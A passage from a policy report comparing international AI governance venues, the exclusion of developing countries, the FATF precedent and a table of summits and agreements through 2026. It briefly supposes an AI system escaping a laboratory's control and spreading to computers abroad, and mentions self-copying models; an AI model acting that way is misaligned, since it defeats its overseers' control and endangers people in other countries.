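Most countries do not take part in these groups. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI reviewed seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7 and Council of Europe processes. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, nearly all of them developing countries, took part in none.

Critics argue that handling the risk in small groups is unfair because everyone is exposed to it. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a system that spread to computers in Brazil, Washington might learn of it through the US–China channel, but Brasília would not. Small groups may also overlook other countries' needs. Experts from a few rich states could write tests in English and miss dangerous answers that a model gives in Swahili or Bengali.

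Defenders of small groups reply that such groups can prepare texts for universal bodies to consider later. This has happened with money laundering. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which published 40 recommendations the following year. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged all UN members to follow the task force's standards, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to them. The task force's members and regional partners inspect one another's laws.

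The case also partly supports the critics. Many countries had little say over the original standards and adopted them because banks might avoid countries that the task force publicly listed as weak performers. A small group working on AI could do better by letting outsiders change its draft before finalizing it, although that would take longer and might weaken the text.

The UN could build on what the summits have already produced. Bengio's international report showed that experts nominated by about 30 governments could agree on a description of the risks, and the General Assembly later created a panel to do similar work for all UN members. The Paris signatories could likewise offer their tests and reporting format to the Global Dialogue. But nothing obliges them to, and governments may feel that a declaration among friendly governments is enough.

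The venues compare as follows on the four questions:

| Venue | Names catastrophic AI risk? | Includes the United States and China? | Creates duties? | Checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Yes | Both | No | No |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Yes | United States only, plus a Chinese company | Voluntary company promises | No outside check |
| Paris summit, 2025 | No | China only | No | No |
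| New Delhi summit, 2026 | No | Both | No | No |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 2026 | Partly: human control and "serious risks" | Neither | No, but asks for mandatory testing | No, but asks for verification |
| Paris call, 2026 | Yes | Neither state, but some American companies | Political commitments | Promises independent evaluation |
| US–China arrangement, 2026 | No, only "risks" and "incidents" | Both | Only to talk and set up a channel | No |
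| Network of safety institutes | Studies some severe risks | United States only | No | Members can test models, usually with companies' consent |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Yes, including weapons and self-copying models | United States only | Voluntary code | Companies report on themselves |
| Council of Europe convention | No | United States signed; China did not | Yes, for states that ratify | States report to a conference |
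| British plan for the G20 | Not yet known | Both are members | Not yet known | Not yet known |
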